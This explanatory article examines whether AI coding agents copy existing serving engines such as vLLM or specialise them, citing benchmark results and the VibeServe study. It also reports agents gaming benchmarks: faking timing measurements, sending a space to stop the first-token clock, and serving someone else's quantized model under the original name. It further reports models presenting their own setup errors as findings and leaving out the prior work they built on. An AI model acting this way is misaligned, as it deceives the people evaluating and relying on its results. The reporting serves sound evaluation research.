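# Whether AI agents copy a reference system or specialise it, and how to tell

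## What would it mean for an agent to copy a reference system instead of specialising?

Coding agents are language models that edit files, run commands and measure results over many steps without a person directing each one. In 2026, several research groups began asking these agents to build whole systems, each for one particular model, machine and pattern of use. Most of the published evidence concerns serving engines, the programs that run a language model and answer many requests at once. Anyone can download a good serving engine, so an agent asked to produce one can study an existing engine, start from its code, or simply run it and submit it.

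*InferenceBench* (2026) sets a task of this kind. The agent gets a language model with seven billion parameters (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3), one Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU), internet access and two hours to set up the fastest server it can. It may write its own server or adopt an existing engine, and its instructions include the line "Do not settle for a default configuration if optimization is possible". Nearly every run in the benchmark ended with some form of vLLM, which is one of the two main open serving engines, along with SGLang. Suppose an agent installs vLLM, changes one setting, checks that the server responds, and stops. The server is fast and within the rules, but most of its speed comes from work vLLM's developers did before the agent started, and the score does not separate their contribution from the agent's.

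### How a server answers a request

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* splits the work on each request into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token, and the GPU's computing speed is usually the limit. In decode, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time. The GPU has to load all the model's weights from memory for each one, so memory speed matters most. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text at every step, the engine stores intermediate results from the model's attention layers, called keys and values, for every token so far. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text, and much of an engine's design goes into managing it.

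Loading the weights takes the same time whether one request or fifty are waiting for their next token, so engines batch requests, processing many in the same pass. vLLM updates the batch after every pass, so a new request can join while older ones are still running (continuous batching). Larger batches raise throughput, the number of tokens or requests per second across all users, but they also slow each pass, so each user waits longer for the next token.

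Two measures capture what one user sees. Time to first token (TTFT) runs from sending the request to receiving the first token, and time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap after that:

TPOT = (time of last token − time of first token) / (number of output tokens − 1)

If the first token of a 101-token answer arrives after 0.3 seconds and the last after 2.3 seconds, TTFT is 0.3 seconds and TPOT is 2.0/100 seconds, or 20 milliseconds.

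Prefix caching shortens prefill by keeping and reusing cache entries when several requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a hash for each block from its own tokens and the previous block's hash. It then finds the longest run of blocks from the start of the prompt that it already holds, and runs prefill only on the rest.

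Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by using a method that needs little compute, often a small second model, to guess the next *k* tokens. The large model then checks all of them in one pass. Working from left to right, the engine accepts a guess if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise it accepts the guess with probability p(large)/p(small). At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution and discards the remaining guesses. Gordic notes that the output has the same distribution as ordinary decoding, while one pass can yield up to *k* + 1 tokens. The speedup depends on how many guesses are accepted.

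How much any of this helps depends on the workload, the pattern of requests the server has to handle. Prefix caching, for example, does nothing for prompts that share no text. *InferenceBench* scores TTFT on a workload of prompts of about 8,000 tokens sent one at a time, TPOT on a workload with answers of about 8,000 tokens, and throughput on a workload with up to 64 requests at once. Specialisation here means making design choices that help because of known features of the target workload and that nobody would make for a general system.

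### The roles an existing system can play

*VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of cooperating agents to write a complete serving engine for one target. It uses existing software in several ways, including as a correctness reference. The user supplies a slow but trusted implementation of the model, usually from the Hugging Face Transformers library, and a script compares each candidate's outputs with those of this reference. Every acceptable system has to agree with the reference, so agreement is not evidence of copying.

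vLLM and SGLang appear as baselines, the systems whose measured performance the agents' result has to match or beat. They are also a source of ideas. The agents can consult a library of short guides that Kamahori and colleagues distilled from the research literature and from the source code of vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, which is Nvidia's engine. Some of the guides tell the agent where in an engine's code to find a given mechanism.

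An engine can also supply the starting code. In a seeded run, the agent starts with the engine's files and edits them, while in a from-scratch run it starts with an empty repository. Finally, the engine can be the finished product, as in the opening case. One engine often has two roles at once, which can muddle a comparison. In InferenceBench, vLLM with default settings is a baseline, and vLLM is also most agents' finished product, so the benchmark largely compares vLLM with itself.

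### A scale of reuse

An agent can hand in an existing engine unchanged, design a new one, or do something in between. The table orders these cases roughly by how far the final design departs from the existing engine because of the workload.

| Grade | What the agent hands in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running the engine unchanged | An existing engine with default settings | vLLM started with little more than a model name and a port |
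| 2. Tuning its settings | The same code with other options | vLLM with lower-precision weights or a different batch limit |
| 3. Wrapping it | The engine plus new code around it | A speech model added to vLLM as a plug-in, with vLLM's own scheduler left alone |
| 4. Rewriting the same design | New code, familiar design | A fresh engine for Llama-3.1-8B built from the techniques vLLM already uses |
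| 5. Changing parts for the workload | An existing design with some components rebuilt | vLLM with prefix caching reworked for one model and one known shared prompt |
| 6. Redesigning around the workload | A system whose structure follows from the requests | An engine for code editing that treats the old file as a guess at the new one |

A system with a low grade can still be fast. For comparison with the agents, *InferenceBench* ran ordinary automatic search over vLLM's documented options for two hours. The best search stayed at grade 2 and reached 11.53 times the speed of a plain PyTorch server, averaged over four workloads, compared with 4.05 times for vLLM's defaults.

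Grade 4 is the hardest to recognise. Every modern engine is tuned for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, and Kamahori and colleagues describe the techniques for this case as well known. Their agents wrote an engine for it that matched vLLM's speed. A rewrite of vLLM's design would be expected to perform about the same, but equal speed doesn't prove that the engine was one. Such a rewrite might share no code with vLLM, so a tool that compares source files would not flag it as a copy.

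For grade 6, the clearest example is code editing, as described in *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026). When a user asks for a bug fix, the corrected file is mostly the old file, so the user's program can send the old file along as a prediction of the answer. The engine checks 16 predicted tokens per pass, keeps the longest stretch that matches, and returns to ordinary decoding at the first mismatch. This is speculative decoding with guesses that take no computation to produce. The engine must carry a separate stream of predicted tokens for every request and recover cleanly when the prediction fails, which affects scheduling, the record kept for each request, and the choice of tokens. The agents' engine handles requests this way from the outset.

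The same specialised idea can appear at different grades. Olmo-Hybrid-7B mixes attention layers with layers that compress the whole past into one fixed-size state and overwrite it at every token. Ordinary prefix caching fails for those layers because they have no per-token entries to look up. Instead, the engine has to save a snapshot of the state exactly where the shared text ends. The designer of a general engine can't know in advance where that will be, but a designer who knows that every request opens with the same 32,000 tokens can have the engine take one snapshot and use it for all of them. An agent could write this into a new engine or add it to vLLM, and the design choice would rest on the same fact about the workload even though the code's origin would differ.

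An agent can both reuse and specialise in a single run. For a task that required JSON answers on a MacBook, the VibeServe agents built on mlx_lm, a package for running language models on Apple's chips, and on XGrammar, a library that blocks tokens which would break the required format. They wrote new code to make these work together with speculative decoding. They also raised the number of prompt tokens mlx_lm processes at a time from 512 to 2,048, so that the prompts, which were about 1,300 tokens long, would go through in one piece. This last change counts only as tuning on the scale, but the agents made it because of the workload. Copying, in the sense that matters for the evidence, is therefore narrower than reuse. An agent copies to the extent that the reference system's design explains why its result performs well and the agent's choices did not depend on facts about the target workload.

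### The claim in the first version of VibeServe

Kamahori and colleagues themselves raised the concern that an agent given guides to the inner workings of vLLM and SGLang may look like an agent told to reproduce them. In Section 3.4 of their paper's first version, from May 2026, they denied that the guides amount to asking for a copy. They added that reusing the baselines is not competitive in long-tail scenarios, meaning combinations of model, hardware and requests that general engines were not designed around.

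The denial is about what the researchers asked for. The second statement is about what would happen if an agent did reuse a baseline. Supporting it requires a run in which the same agents, with the same time, workload and correctness check, start from the existing engine and may change it freely. If they end up well behind the runs that started from an empty repository, the statement holds for those agents and that target.

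Version 1 contains no such run, though a later version of the paper adds seeded runs. In version 1, the agents wrote all six systems from scratch, and the existing engines appear only as baselines. The comparisons show that the old engine, as the researchers configured it, was slower on those workloads. This is evidence against grade 1 of the scale, and against grade 2 to the extent that they tuned the baseline well. It doesn't show what an agent could have achieved by wrapping the engine or rebuilding parts of it.

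The code-editing result suggests how much this could matter. The agents' engine was 5.95 times as fast as plain vLLM, but only about twice as fast as vLLM with ordinary speculative decoding switched on, so a feature vLLM already had removed most of the gap. Nobody had yet measured how much of the remaining gap an agent could close by editing vLLM's code.

Kamahori and colleagues say that supporting predicted outputs in vLLM would take non-trivial changes to several of its central components. That is plausible, but their paper's premise is that coding agents have made laborious engineering much easier, and if so, they have presumably made vLLM easier to change too. But agents may also cope worse with a large unfamiliar codebase than with one they wrote themselves, and only a measurement can settle which effect is larger.

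Two of the six cases don't fit the statement well. Neither vLLM nor its multimodal extension could run the image-generation model Show-o2, so the agent could not reuse either engine unchanged, and the baseline was the model's own research code. In the MacBook case, the winning system ran 2.6 times as fast as the baseline, mlx_lm, but was built on mlx_lm itself. That looks more like a successful reuse of the baseline than evidence against reusing it.

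### Why reuse is often right, and why the distinction still matters

For someone who needs a server, handing in vLLM is often the best decision. Its default configuration already includes continuous batching, careful management of the key-value cache, fast attention routines and a method for replaying recorded sequences of GPU work with little overhead. On the *InferenceBench* workload with up to 64 simultaneous requests, vLLM's defaults ran at 48.69 times the speed of the PyTorch server, while the best agent averaged 33.93 times. The agents' averages are lowered by failed runs, which count as no improvement. Still, an agent that started vLLM and changed nothing would have beaten the average of every agent tested.

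A new engine also takes money to build and work to maintain. Kamahori and colleagues report that their agents needed 60 rounds and 25 hours to match vLLM on Llama-3.1-8B, which cost about $744 in model usage and GPU time at list prices. The user could have had the same performance by installing vLLM. They also did not measure how easy the generated systems are to maintain, whereas an established engine has maintainers who fix its bugs.

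Copying a reference system becomes a problem when someone treats the result as evidence of what agents can design. *ServerBench* (2026) asks agents to design complete serving systems and scores them on the value of the service per dollar spent on GPUs. That score is enough for an operator, wherever the design came from, but not for a researcher who wants to predict how the agent will do on a new chip or on a model that no engine supports. If the agent's speed came from vLLM, the score mostly reflects how well vLLM suits the task, and it gives little reason to expect a good result where there is no suitable system to copy. *InferenceBench* cites a similar concern as a motive for its own design, namely that agents could score well on many earlier benchmarks by recalling a known recipe and adjusting a few numbers.

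### Copying, cheating the measurement, and breach of copyright

Copying a reference system differs from cheating the measurement because a copied server still does the work that the task asks for. In one *InferenceBench* run, a server reported a decode speed of 118 million tokens per second and, judging by the logs, the agent had subverted the timing. It still passed the separate accuracy check, with 122 correct answers out of 500 against a threshold of 121.6. The benchmark uses a second AI agent to look for cheating, which includes returning text prepared in advance, swapping in a different model and passing requests to an outside service. This second agent flagged 11 of 180 runs. The list of permitted methods includes adopting vLLM, so an agent can copy everything and pass this inspection.

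In VibeServe, the agent that judges correctness looks for similar tricks, such as storing finished answers and looking them up by prompt. A server that relies on stored answers fails on new prompts, which an unmodified copy of vLLM handles well. A cheating server can also be entirely the agent's own work. Checks for cheating therefore reveal very little about whether the agent copied, and a run that passes them could fall at any grade of the scale.

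Whether an agent has copied a reference system is a separate question from whether it has infringed copyright. Kamahori and colleagues list vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM as open-source software under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code if they pass on the licence, keep the required notices and mark the files they changed. An agent that submits all of vLLM with its notices intact has therefore copied the whole system without infringing copyright. If an agent designs an original engine but pastes in one vLLM file and deletes its notices, it may well be in breach. Copyright also protects code as written but generally not the underlying methods, so reimplementing vLLM's design in new code would usually raise no legal question, even though this is one of the main things a test for copying has to detect.

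## When agents may choose freely, how often do they just run an existing engine?

Agents submitted vLLM as their final server in 169 of the 180 runs on *InferenceBench* (94%). One run ended with SGLang and one with a custom launcher, and the researchers could not recover a final server for the other nine. No agent submitted TensorRT-LLM, although the prompt listed it as an option.

The agents were free to do something other than run an existing engine. Each started without any server code, in a workspace that held the model's weights, standard build tools and a script for measuring progress. It had full control of the machine and could write its own GPU code. If it stopped early, a wrapper program prompted it to continue until the two hours were up. The researchers tested 15 configurations, each a language model paired with a program that lets it run commands, such as Claude Code or Codex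 CLI. Every configuration attempted four scenarios three times, and the final score came from different requests than those the agent could practise on. Three scenarios are the prefill, decode and throughput workloads described earlier. The fourth is a balanced workload with four requests at a time, prompts of about 4,000 tokens and answers of about 2,000, and its score combines TTFT, TPOT and throughput.

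In each scenario the score is the speedup over a plain PyTorch server, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the four speedups:

overall = (prefill × decode × throughput × balanced)^(1/4)

A server's speed counts only if the server passes two gates. The quality gate requires at least 95% of the PyTorch server's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions, so that an agent can't gain speed by making the model much less accurate. For the integrity gate, a second AI agent looks for cheating. It caught two runs, for example, in which the server sent a single space before reading the prompt, which stopped the clock on time to first token (TTFT). When the researchers checked 50 runs by hand, they found one violation the second agent had missed and no false accusations.

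Of the 180 runs, 117 passed both gates, 34 failed or didn't complete the quality check, 18 left no working server, and the inspector flagged 11. All 63 unsuccessful runs count as a speedup of 1, the same as the PyTorch server.

### What the agents did after choosing vLLM

Agents rarely searched through vLLM's options. In 31% of runs the agent never launched vLLM with non-default options, in 61% it tried one distinct set of them, in 6% two, and in only 2% three or more. The median run restarted its server once, and 81% of restarts used exactly the same options as before, which suggests the agent was recovering from a crash. Of the 117 runs that passed both gates, 105 had vLLM as the final server and tried at most one set of options.

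One set of launch options can combine several choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best-scoring model, typically combined lower-precision weights, larger batch limits, prefix caching and a little speculative decoding. An agent that tried only one set may therefore have chosen its settings carefully, but it never compared them with a second set. The counts also miss any edits to vLLM's source code, because these don't appear in the launch options. By these counts, most runs fall in the first two grades of reuse, running the engine unchanged or tuning its settings, but a few could belong in higher grades.

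In one run of the decode scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 had vLLM working after 28 minutes and said it would now optimise. It tried two small changes without fully comparing either, and one restart ran out of memory. For roughly the last 90 minutes, it repeated readiness checks and restated its plan, reasoning that further changes might break a valid server.

That caution makes some sense, because a broken final server scores no better than PyTorch. But an agent can save a working launch script, experiment, and go back to the saved script if the experiment fails. The researchers found no clear case of this among the 63 unsuccessful runs. A GPT-5.4 run outside that group, on the prefill scenario, did better. It kept its first launcher as a baseline and rejected a more aggressive version that looked good in a short test but not in a longer one. It then changed single options on the stable version.

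The agents usually knew the relevant techniques by name. Quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory and time, came up in 96% of transcripts. Chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces so that other requests can proceed in between, came up in 97%, speculative decoding in 84% and prefix caching in 74%. *InferenceBench* concludes that the agents were limited by their ability to turn this knowledge into experiments.

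The percentages slightly overstate the evidence for this, because the prompt lists quantization and chunked prefill among the things to try. It doesn't list speculative decoding or prefix caching, so those two figures are better evidence of what the models knew unaided. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 the prompt without the list. GPT-5.4's overall score fell from 5.08 to 2.62, and in most runs it never tried quantizing the weights. It had confused this with a separate option that stores the key-value cache at lower precision, and concluded that quantization didn't help. Opus 4.7 scored about the same with or without the list. At least in these runs, some of the knowledge in GPT-5.4's transcripts had come from the prompt.

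### Parameter search as a control

Since nearly every agent used vLLM, comparing their servers with PyTorch mostly shows that vLLM is fast. A more useful comparison is with a procedure that also uses vLLM but does no engineering. The researchers ran three such procedures for two hours each, searching over options in vLLM's documentation. Random search repeatedly launches the engine with random settings and measures it. The other two, SMAC and TPE, use the results so far to choose the next settings. The options covered batch limits, memory use, prefix caching, chunked prefill, quantization, the attention routine and the number of tokens to guess in speculative decoding.

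The table gives speedups over the PyTorch server. TGI (Text Generation Inference) is a serving engine from Hugging Face.

| Method | Prefill | Decode | Throughput | Balanced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC search over vLLM's options | 4.37 | 15.23 | 46.70 | 5.69 | 11.53 |
| Random search over vLLM's options | 4.21 | 11.34 | 41.81 | 5.42 | 10.20 |
| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.47 | 12.03 | 33.93 | 3.01 | 8.08 |
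| vLLM defaults | 1.25 | 2.25 | 48.69 | 1.96 | 4.05 |
| SGLang defaults | 1.22 | 1.77 | 51.12 | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| TGI defaults | 1.14 | 1.37 | 41.94 | 1.80 | 3.30 |

Random search over vLLM's options, which uses no information about the workload except the measured scores, reached about 2.8 times the overall speed of vLLM's defaults. The best agent reached 2.0 times, and eight of the 15 agents were slower overall than the defaults.

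Search is the key control because it measures how much speed the existing engine can supply without any new design. An agent that scores 8.08 may have reasoned carefully about long prompts and long answers, but its score isn't evidence of that, since a script that picks settings at random scores higher. Only a score clearly above the search result would start to suggest that the agent had contributed something vLLM's options didn't already offer. A low score doesn't show that the agent copied, though, because it could have written an original engine that happens to be slow.

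The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. People chose which options the search would try, although an agent can print the full list with one command. The search also didn't have to assemble a server, and it reported the best settings that passed the gates, whereas an agent could find good settings and then overwrite them.

To remove the first disadvantage, setup, the researchers gave two agents a working but untuned vLLM server at the start. Passing runs out of 12 rose from 10 to 12 for GPT-5.4 and from 5 to 11 for Claude Opus 4.7. Their overall speedups across the four scenarios work out at about 6.2 and 7.8, still well short of the 11.53 achieved by search. The median number of option sets they tried rose from one to two, and they rarely tested another engine. Installation difficulties therefore explain many of the failed runs but only part of the gap to search.

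To correct for the other disadvantage, the researchers rescored each run by the best valid configuration the agent had measured at any point. Claude Opus 4.6's overall score doubled from 3.89 to 7.77, because it had found much better servers than the ones it submitted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 8.08 to 9.44 and stayed first. Taking the best agent in each scenario gives 12.34, above the 11.53 from search.

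*InferenceBench* takes this as evidence that agents have the raw ability to match or exceed search. But 12.34 is a composite of the best of 15 agents in each scenario, and no single agent scored above 9.44. The equivalent composite for search, using the best method and engine in each scenario, is 14.30. Stronger evidence for the agents comes from two individual scenarios, where their best configurations reached 7.84 on prefill and 18.07 on decode, against 5.06 and 15.23 for the best search on any engine. Those servers would be the natural place to look for design beyond the documented options, though the rescoring records only their speed.

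### The throughput scenario

Plain vLLM and SGLang with its defaults both beat every agent's average on the throughput scenario. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 33.93 across three working servers. It passed all 12 of its runs, so failures didn't lower that average. The best configurations measured along the way came to 37.21, well below plain vLLM.

*InferenceBench* attributes this to throughput depending jointly on how the engine forms batches, how full the key-value cache is, and when requests arrive. Changing one option can help or hurt depending on the others, so a short test easily misleads. The search results also suggest a simpler reason why tuning vLLM didn't help. SMAC reached 46.70, slightly below the defaults and within the margin of error. General-purpose engines are built to serve many requests at once, and vLLM's developers seem to have left users little to gain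 from adjusting the searched options on an ordinary model.

Another engine, TGI, offered a large gain. Search over its options reached 77 to 89 times the PyTorch speed, depending on the method. An agent that compared the three engines at their default settings would have missed this, because TGI comes last there, at 41.94. The agent would have had to tune a second engine before ruling it out, and few agents tuned even one for long.

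When the researchers then made GPT-5.4 use TGI, its average throughput rose from 25.84 to 61.38, well above the defaults of all three engines. When they made it use SGLang instead, its prefill speedup rose from 3.53 to 4.62 and its decode speedup from 2.24 to 6.84. So settling on vLLM hurt this agent's results, even though vLLM is a reasonable first choice. Search still did better than the agent on the same engines for prefill and throughput.

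A configuration search can miss good settings that the engine's developers have already found. On SGLang, all three search methods ended at about 32 or 33 on throughput, far below the 51.12 that SGLang gives with its defaults. A search result is therefore only a lower bound on what an engine's options can deliver, and a search used as a control should include the default configuration among its candidates.

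### Did the conditions of the test favour reuse?

Agents on *InferenceBench* have good reason to run an existing engine. They have two hours, while VibeServe's agents needed 25 to write an engine that matched vLLM on Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt also permits reuse, and vLLM supports the model and GPU well. The figure of 169 out of 180 is therefore good evidence of what agents do under these conditions, but we can infer little from it about whether they could design an engine. Their narrow search afterwards is harder to justify, because trying another set of options takes only minutes.

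Extra time brought little improvement after the first two hours. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 budgets of one, two, four and eight hours. Opus 4.5 scored 2.42, 3.37, 3.31 and 3.24, and Sonnet 4.5 followed the same pattern at a lower level. Haiku 4.5 rose slightly, from 1.05 to 1.35. The researchers attribute the slight declines partly to more failed or cheating runs, since a longer session gives an agent more chances to break a working server. The test is weak evidence about how a stronger agent would do with a longer budget, because none of the three models beat vLLM's defaults overall. Eight hours is also only a third of the time VibeServe's agents used.

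The prompt's list of engines begins with vLLM, which might have steered the agents towards it. To test this directly, 24 runs used a version of the prompt without the list. The agents in those runs considered SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy, the last of which isn't in the original prompt either. All 24 runs still ended with vLLM, so the preference evidently came from the models.

Some agents reused more than an engine in those runs. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the integrity gate in six of 12 runs, in many cases because it served a quantized copy of the model that Red Hat had already published, under the original model's name. The rules let an agent quantize the weights it was given but not swap in someone else's. Opus 4.7 also specialised modestly. On the decode and balanced scenarios, it switched on a type of speculative decoding that guesses the next words from phrases already in the text,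 because it had worked out that with so few requests running, guessing ahead mattered more than batch size. This is only tuning on the scale of reuse, but the agent chose the setting to suit the workload.

Instructions about method helped one model more than any other change did. A structured prompt told agents to measure a baseline first, change one thing per experiment, log each result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. It didn't suggest an engine or a technique. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 2.25 to 8.61, which is above every agent in the main results, and from 5 passing runs to 11. GPT-5.4 improved only from 5.08 to 5.51, and neither agent came near the overall result from search. Some of the apparent inability to optimise is therefore due to poor working habits, which a paragraph of instructions can fix in at least some models.

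### The same recipe on other models and machines

If agents apply a remembered recipe, they should do worse where the recipe fits badly. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on two further models with the same two-hour limit. On Qwen3-8B, it passed 9 of 12 runs and reached an overall speedup of 10.79. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a different architecture, mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's weights. On this model, GPT-5.4 passed 5 of 12 runs and reached an overall speedup of 2.24, and all three throughput runs failed or were flagged for cheating.

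The researchers also moved the original task from an H100 to an older Nvidia GPU, the A100. GPT-5.4's prefill speedup fell from 3.53 to 1.22, its throughput speedup from 25.84 to 8.39, and its number of passing runs from 10 to 7. They conclude that the agent was following a recipe rather than optimising strategically.

That explanation may be right, and it fits the behaviour in the transcripts. But neither test includes vLLM's defaults or a parameter search on the new model or machine. All the speedups are relative to a PyTorch server on the same setup, and vLLM may have a smaller advantage over PyTorch on an A100, or be harder to get running with DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In either case, even an agent that adapted well would have scored lower. A parameter search on each new target would separate the two explanations. If the search did well where the agent did badly, the agent's recipe would be the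 cause of its low score.

### Do newer models still fall back on existing methods?

The speedups above are a poor guide to what current agents can reach. The *InferenceBench* runs date from April 2026, and its newest entrants, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have since been superseded. Newer agents on ServerBench did beat existing engines. The tendency to fall back on known methods may last longer, but the evidence on this comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and concerns research work rather than serving engines.

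In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of the six on Epoch's index of capabilities. This finding is about the quality of the work and doesn't show whether the models fell back on known methods.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the previous round of these tests. A model's score is the share of items it satisfies on the rubric that Epoch would apply to a human employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Agents on InferenceBench showed a similar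 gap between the techniques they mentioned and the ones they tested. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models and did not correct its setup.

In a third Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a new method for post-training, the further training a language model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. The task involved neither a tight deadline nor permission to reuse. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye judged the agents' methods against SDPO, a method from a recent paper that the first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen.

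Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol made a small one, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's improvement was 15% of SDPO's. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its more recent training data probably included the SDPO paper. It never identified its method as SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name.

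This is one task in a field where new methods are hard to find, so it can't show how often agents would copy a serving engine if someone asked for an original one. It does suggest that more time and a request for novelty won't reliably stop them from falling back on what they know. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups by Sol and Fable 5 barely acknowledged existing work, even where the models' own reasoning showed that they had built on it. An agent's description of its own design is therefore weak evidence of where the design came from, and the record of what the agent read, searched for and ran is better.

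## What does reusing a baseline cost on unusual workloads?

The InferenceBench agents ran vLLM on a model and GPU that it supports well. Measuring the disadvantages of reuse elsewhere requires jobs that an existing engine fits badly, and a rival system built for each job. VibeServe, by Kamahori and colleagues, provides several such pairs and one ordinary case for comparison.

On an ordinary workload, Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, an operator loses essentially nothing by reusing vLLM. After 60 rounds, the agents' engine equalled vLLM on throughput and time per output token at four request rates, from 8 to 128 per second, and came within 5% of it on time to first token. It beat SGLang by 5% on throughput and 3% on time to first token. The researchers had tuned the vLLM baseline with larger batches, a throughput mode and a scheduler that prepares the next batch while the GPU is busy.

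The unusual cases look very different:

| Task | Machine | Agents' result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code editing with predicted output (Qwen3-32B) | H100 | 5.95 times as fast | vLLM, close to its defaults |
| Same task | H100 | 2.0 times as fast | vLLM with a draft model |
| Hybrid model with a long shared prefix (Olmo-Hybrid-7B) | L4 | 3.45 times the throughput | vLLM, close to its defaults, with prefix caching on |
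| Streaming speech recognition (Moonshine) | L4 | 1.69 times as fast to the first token | A plug-in that adds Moonshine to vLLM |
| JSON answers (Llama-3.1-8B) | MacBook | 2.6 times as fast | mlx_lm, without a draft model |
| Image generation (Show-o2) | MacBook | 6.27 times as fast | The model's research code |
| Same task | H100 | 21.4% lower latency | The model's research code |

Each of these numbers depends on the baseline as much as on the new system. The shared-prefix case has the clearest mechanism.

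### The shared prefix, step by step

Twenty requests arrive together. Each begins with the same 32,768 tokens, adds 128 tokens of its own and asks for 128 tokens of output. An engine that recomputes everything has to process

20 × (32,768 + 128) = 657,920 prompt tokens.

An engine that processes the shared text once, saves its state at the boundary and then handles only the endings has to process

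32,768 + 20 × 128 = 35,328 prompt tokens,

which is about 18.6 times fewer.

When two requests share only their first 32,768 tokens, Olmo-Hybrid's attention layers can easily reuse the earlier work, because the engine can keep the cache entries for those tokens and drop the rest. The recurrent layers each have a single fixed-size state, and *HiState* (2026) explains that the engine can't cut a saved state back to an earlier position. The second request therefore can't use a snapshot taken at token 32,896. The engine needs a snapshot from token 32,768 or earlier, and it must recompute any shared tokens after that snapshot.

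vLLM has two policies for placing these snapshots. Under the one called "align", Kamahori and colleagues write, it saves the state only at the end of each prompt. Every snapshot then includes some request's private 128 tokens, so no other request can use it.

Under the other policy, "all", vLLM saves the state every 80 tokens. Since 80 doesn't divide 32,768, the nearest usable snapshot is at token 32,720. That 48-token gap would matter little by itself. The main problem is memory, because one prompt produces 411 snapshots and the other requests need only one. *FrontierReplay* (2026) reports a snapshot size of 49.1 MiB for Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model of roughly similar size. At that size, 411 snapshots would take nearly 20 GiB. The L4 has 24 GB of memory, and the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take about 14 GB of that. The agents' system avoids both problems by saving only one snapshot,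 at token 32,768.

### Why 18.6 times fewer tokens gave only 3.45 times the speed

Caching the prompt does nothing for the 2,560 output tokens, which the model still has to generate step by step. A later measurement of the finished system gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It ran at 69.9 output tokens per second and vLLM at 22.8, a ratio of 3.06. At those rates the whole job takes about 36.6 seconds on one and 112.3 on the other. Suppose, for illustration, that everything except prefill takes the same time *R* on both, and that prefill takes vLLM *P* seconds:

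P + R = 112.3

P/18.6 + R = 36.6

This gives *P* ≈ 80 and *R* ≈ 32. Even if prefill took no time, the job would run only about 3.5 times as fast as on vLLM.

The true split will differ. The private tokens take more compute than average, because in the attention layers each one attends to the whole shared text. Sharing the prefix also frees memory, which can speed up decode.

The same saving in tokens can produce a much larger speedup. In a run that started from vLLM's code, the agents tested this workload with a working prefix cache on and off. Throughput was 6.04 tokens per second without the cache and 74.98 with it, or 12.4 times as high. The uncached engine was far slower than the plain vLLM baseline, which left more room for improvement.

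### Could another general engine have found the boundary?

Kamahori and colleagues argue that vLLM's two policies can't express the snapshot this workload needs. That may be true, but other general systems place their snapshots differently. The stock server of llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers and phones, saves recurrent state where a user's message begins, according to *Tandem* (2026). If the shared text were instructions that came before each user's message, that rule would put a snapshot in about the right place without any knowledge of the workload. *FrontierReplay* describes a research cache, Marconi, that stops processing at the point where prompts branch. SGLang also supports prefix caching for hybrid models, according to a post on the PyTorch blog. The VibeServe comparison for this task includes only vLLM.

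General methods use extra time and memory when the boundary isn't known in advance. *RadixFlow* (2026) explains that its designers chose not to save a snapshot at every branch because their prototypes spent time copying states and filled memory with unused snapshots. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) treats the choice as an optimisation problem, in which an engine with room for *M* snapshots places them to minimise the expected recomputation. The VibeServe task is the easy case because one snapshot is enough (*M* = 1).

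vLLM's slowness seems partly specific to this prompt length and this small GPU. When the researchers halved the shared prefix to 16,384 tokens, plain vLLM sped up nearly sixfold, from 22.8 to 133.6 tokens per second. If vLLM had recomputed the prefix at both lengths, halving it should have cut the prefill work by a factor of between two and four, since attention work grows with the square of the length and the rest grows in proportion. So vLLM was probably either reusing the shorter prefix or no longer running short of memory. Either way, the 3.45 figure measures the performance lost by reusing the baseline at one difficult setting, and operators with shorter prompts or a larger GPU may lose much less.

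### How strong were the other baselines?

On code editing, vLLM can get much of the 5.95-times speedup from its own speculative decoding. It ran about three times as fast with EAGLE3, a small trained draft model that guesses seven tokens at a time, as it did without a draft model. The agents' engine reached 2.9 times in its third round, when it began to check the user's prediction, and better block sizes and bookkeeping brought it to 5.95 times by round 14. Its 2.0-times speedup over vLLM with EAGLE3 is therefore the better estimate of what specialisation added.

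Even that may be too high, because vLLM has a closer substitute, which guesses the next words from phrases already in the text. Claude Opus 4.7 chose this method in some InferenceBench runs. A request to edit a file normally contains the file, so the method should make many of the same guesses without a new interface. Kamahori and colleagues used it as a baseline in a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B but report no such comparison for code editing.

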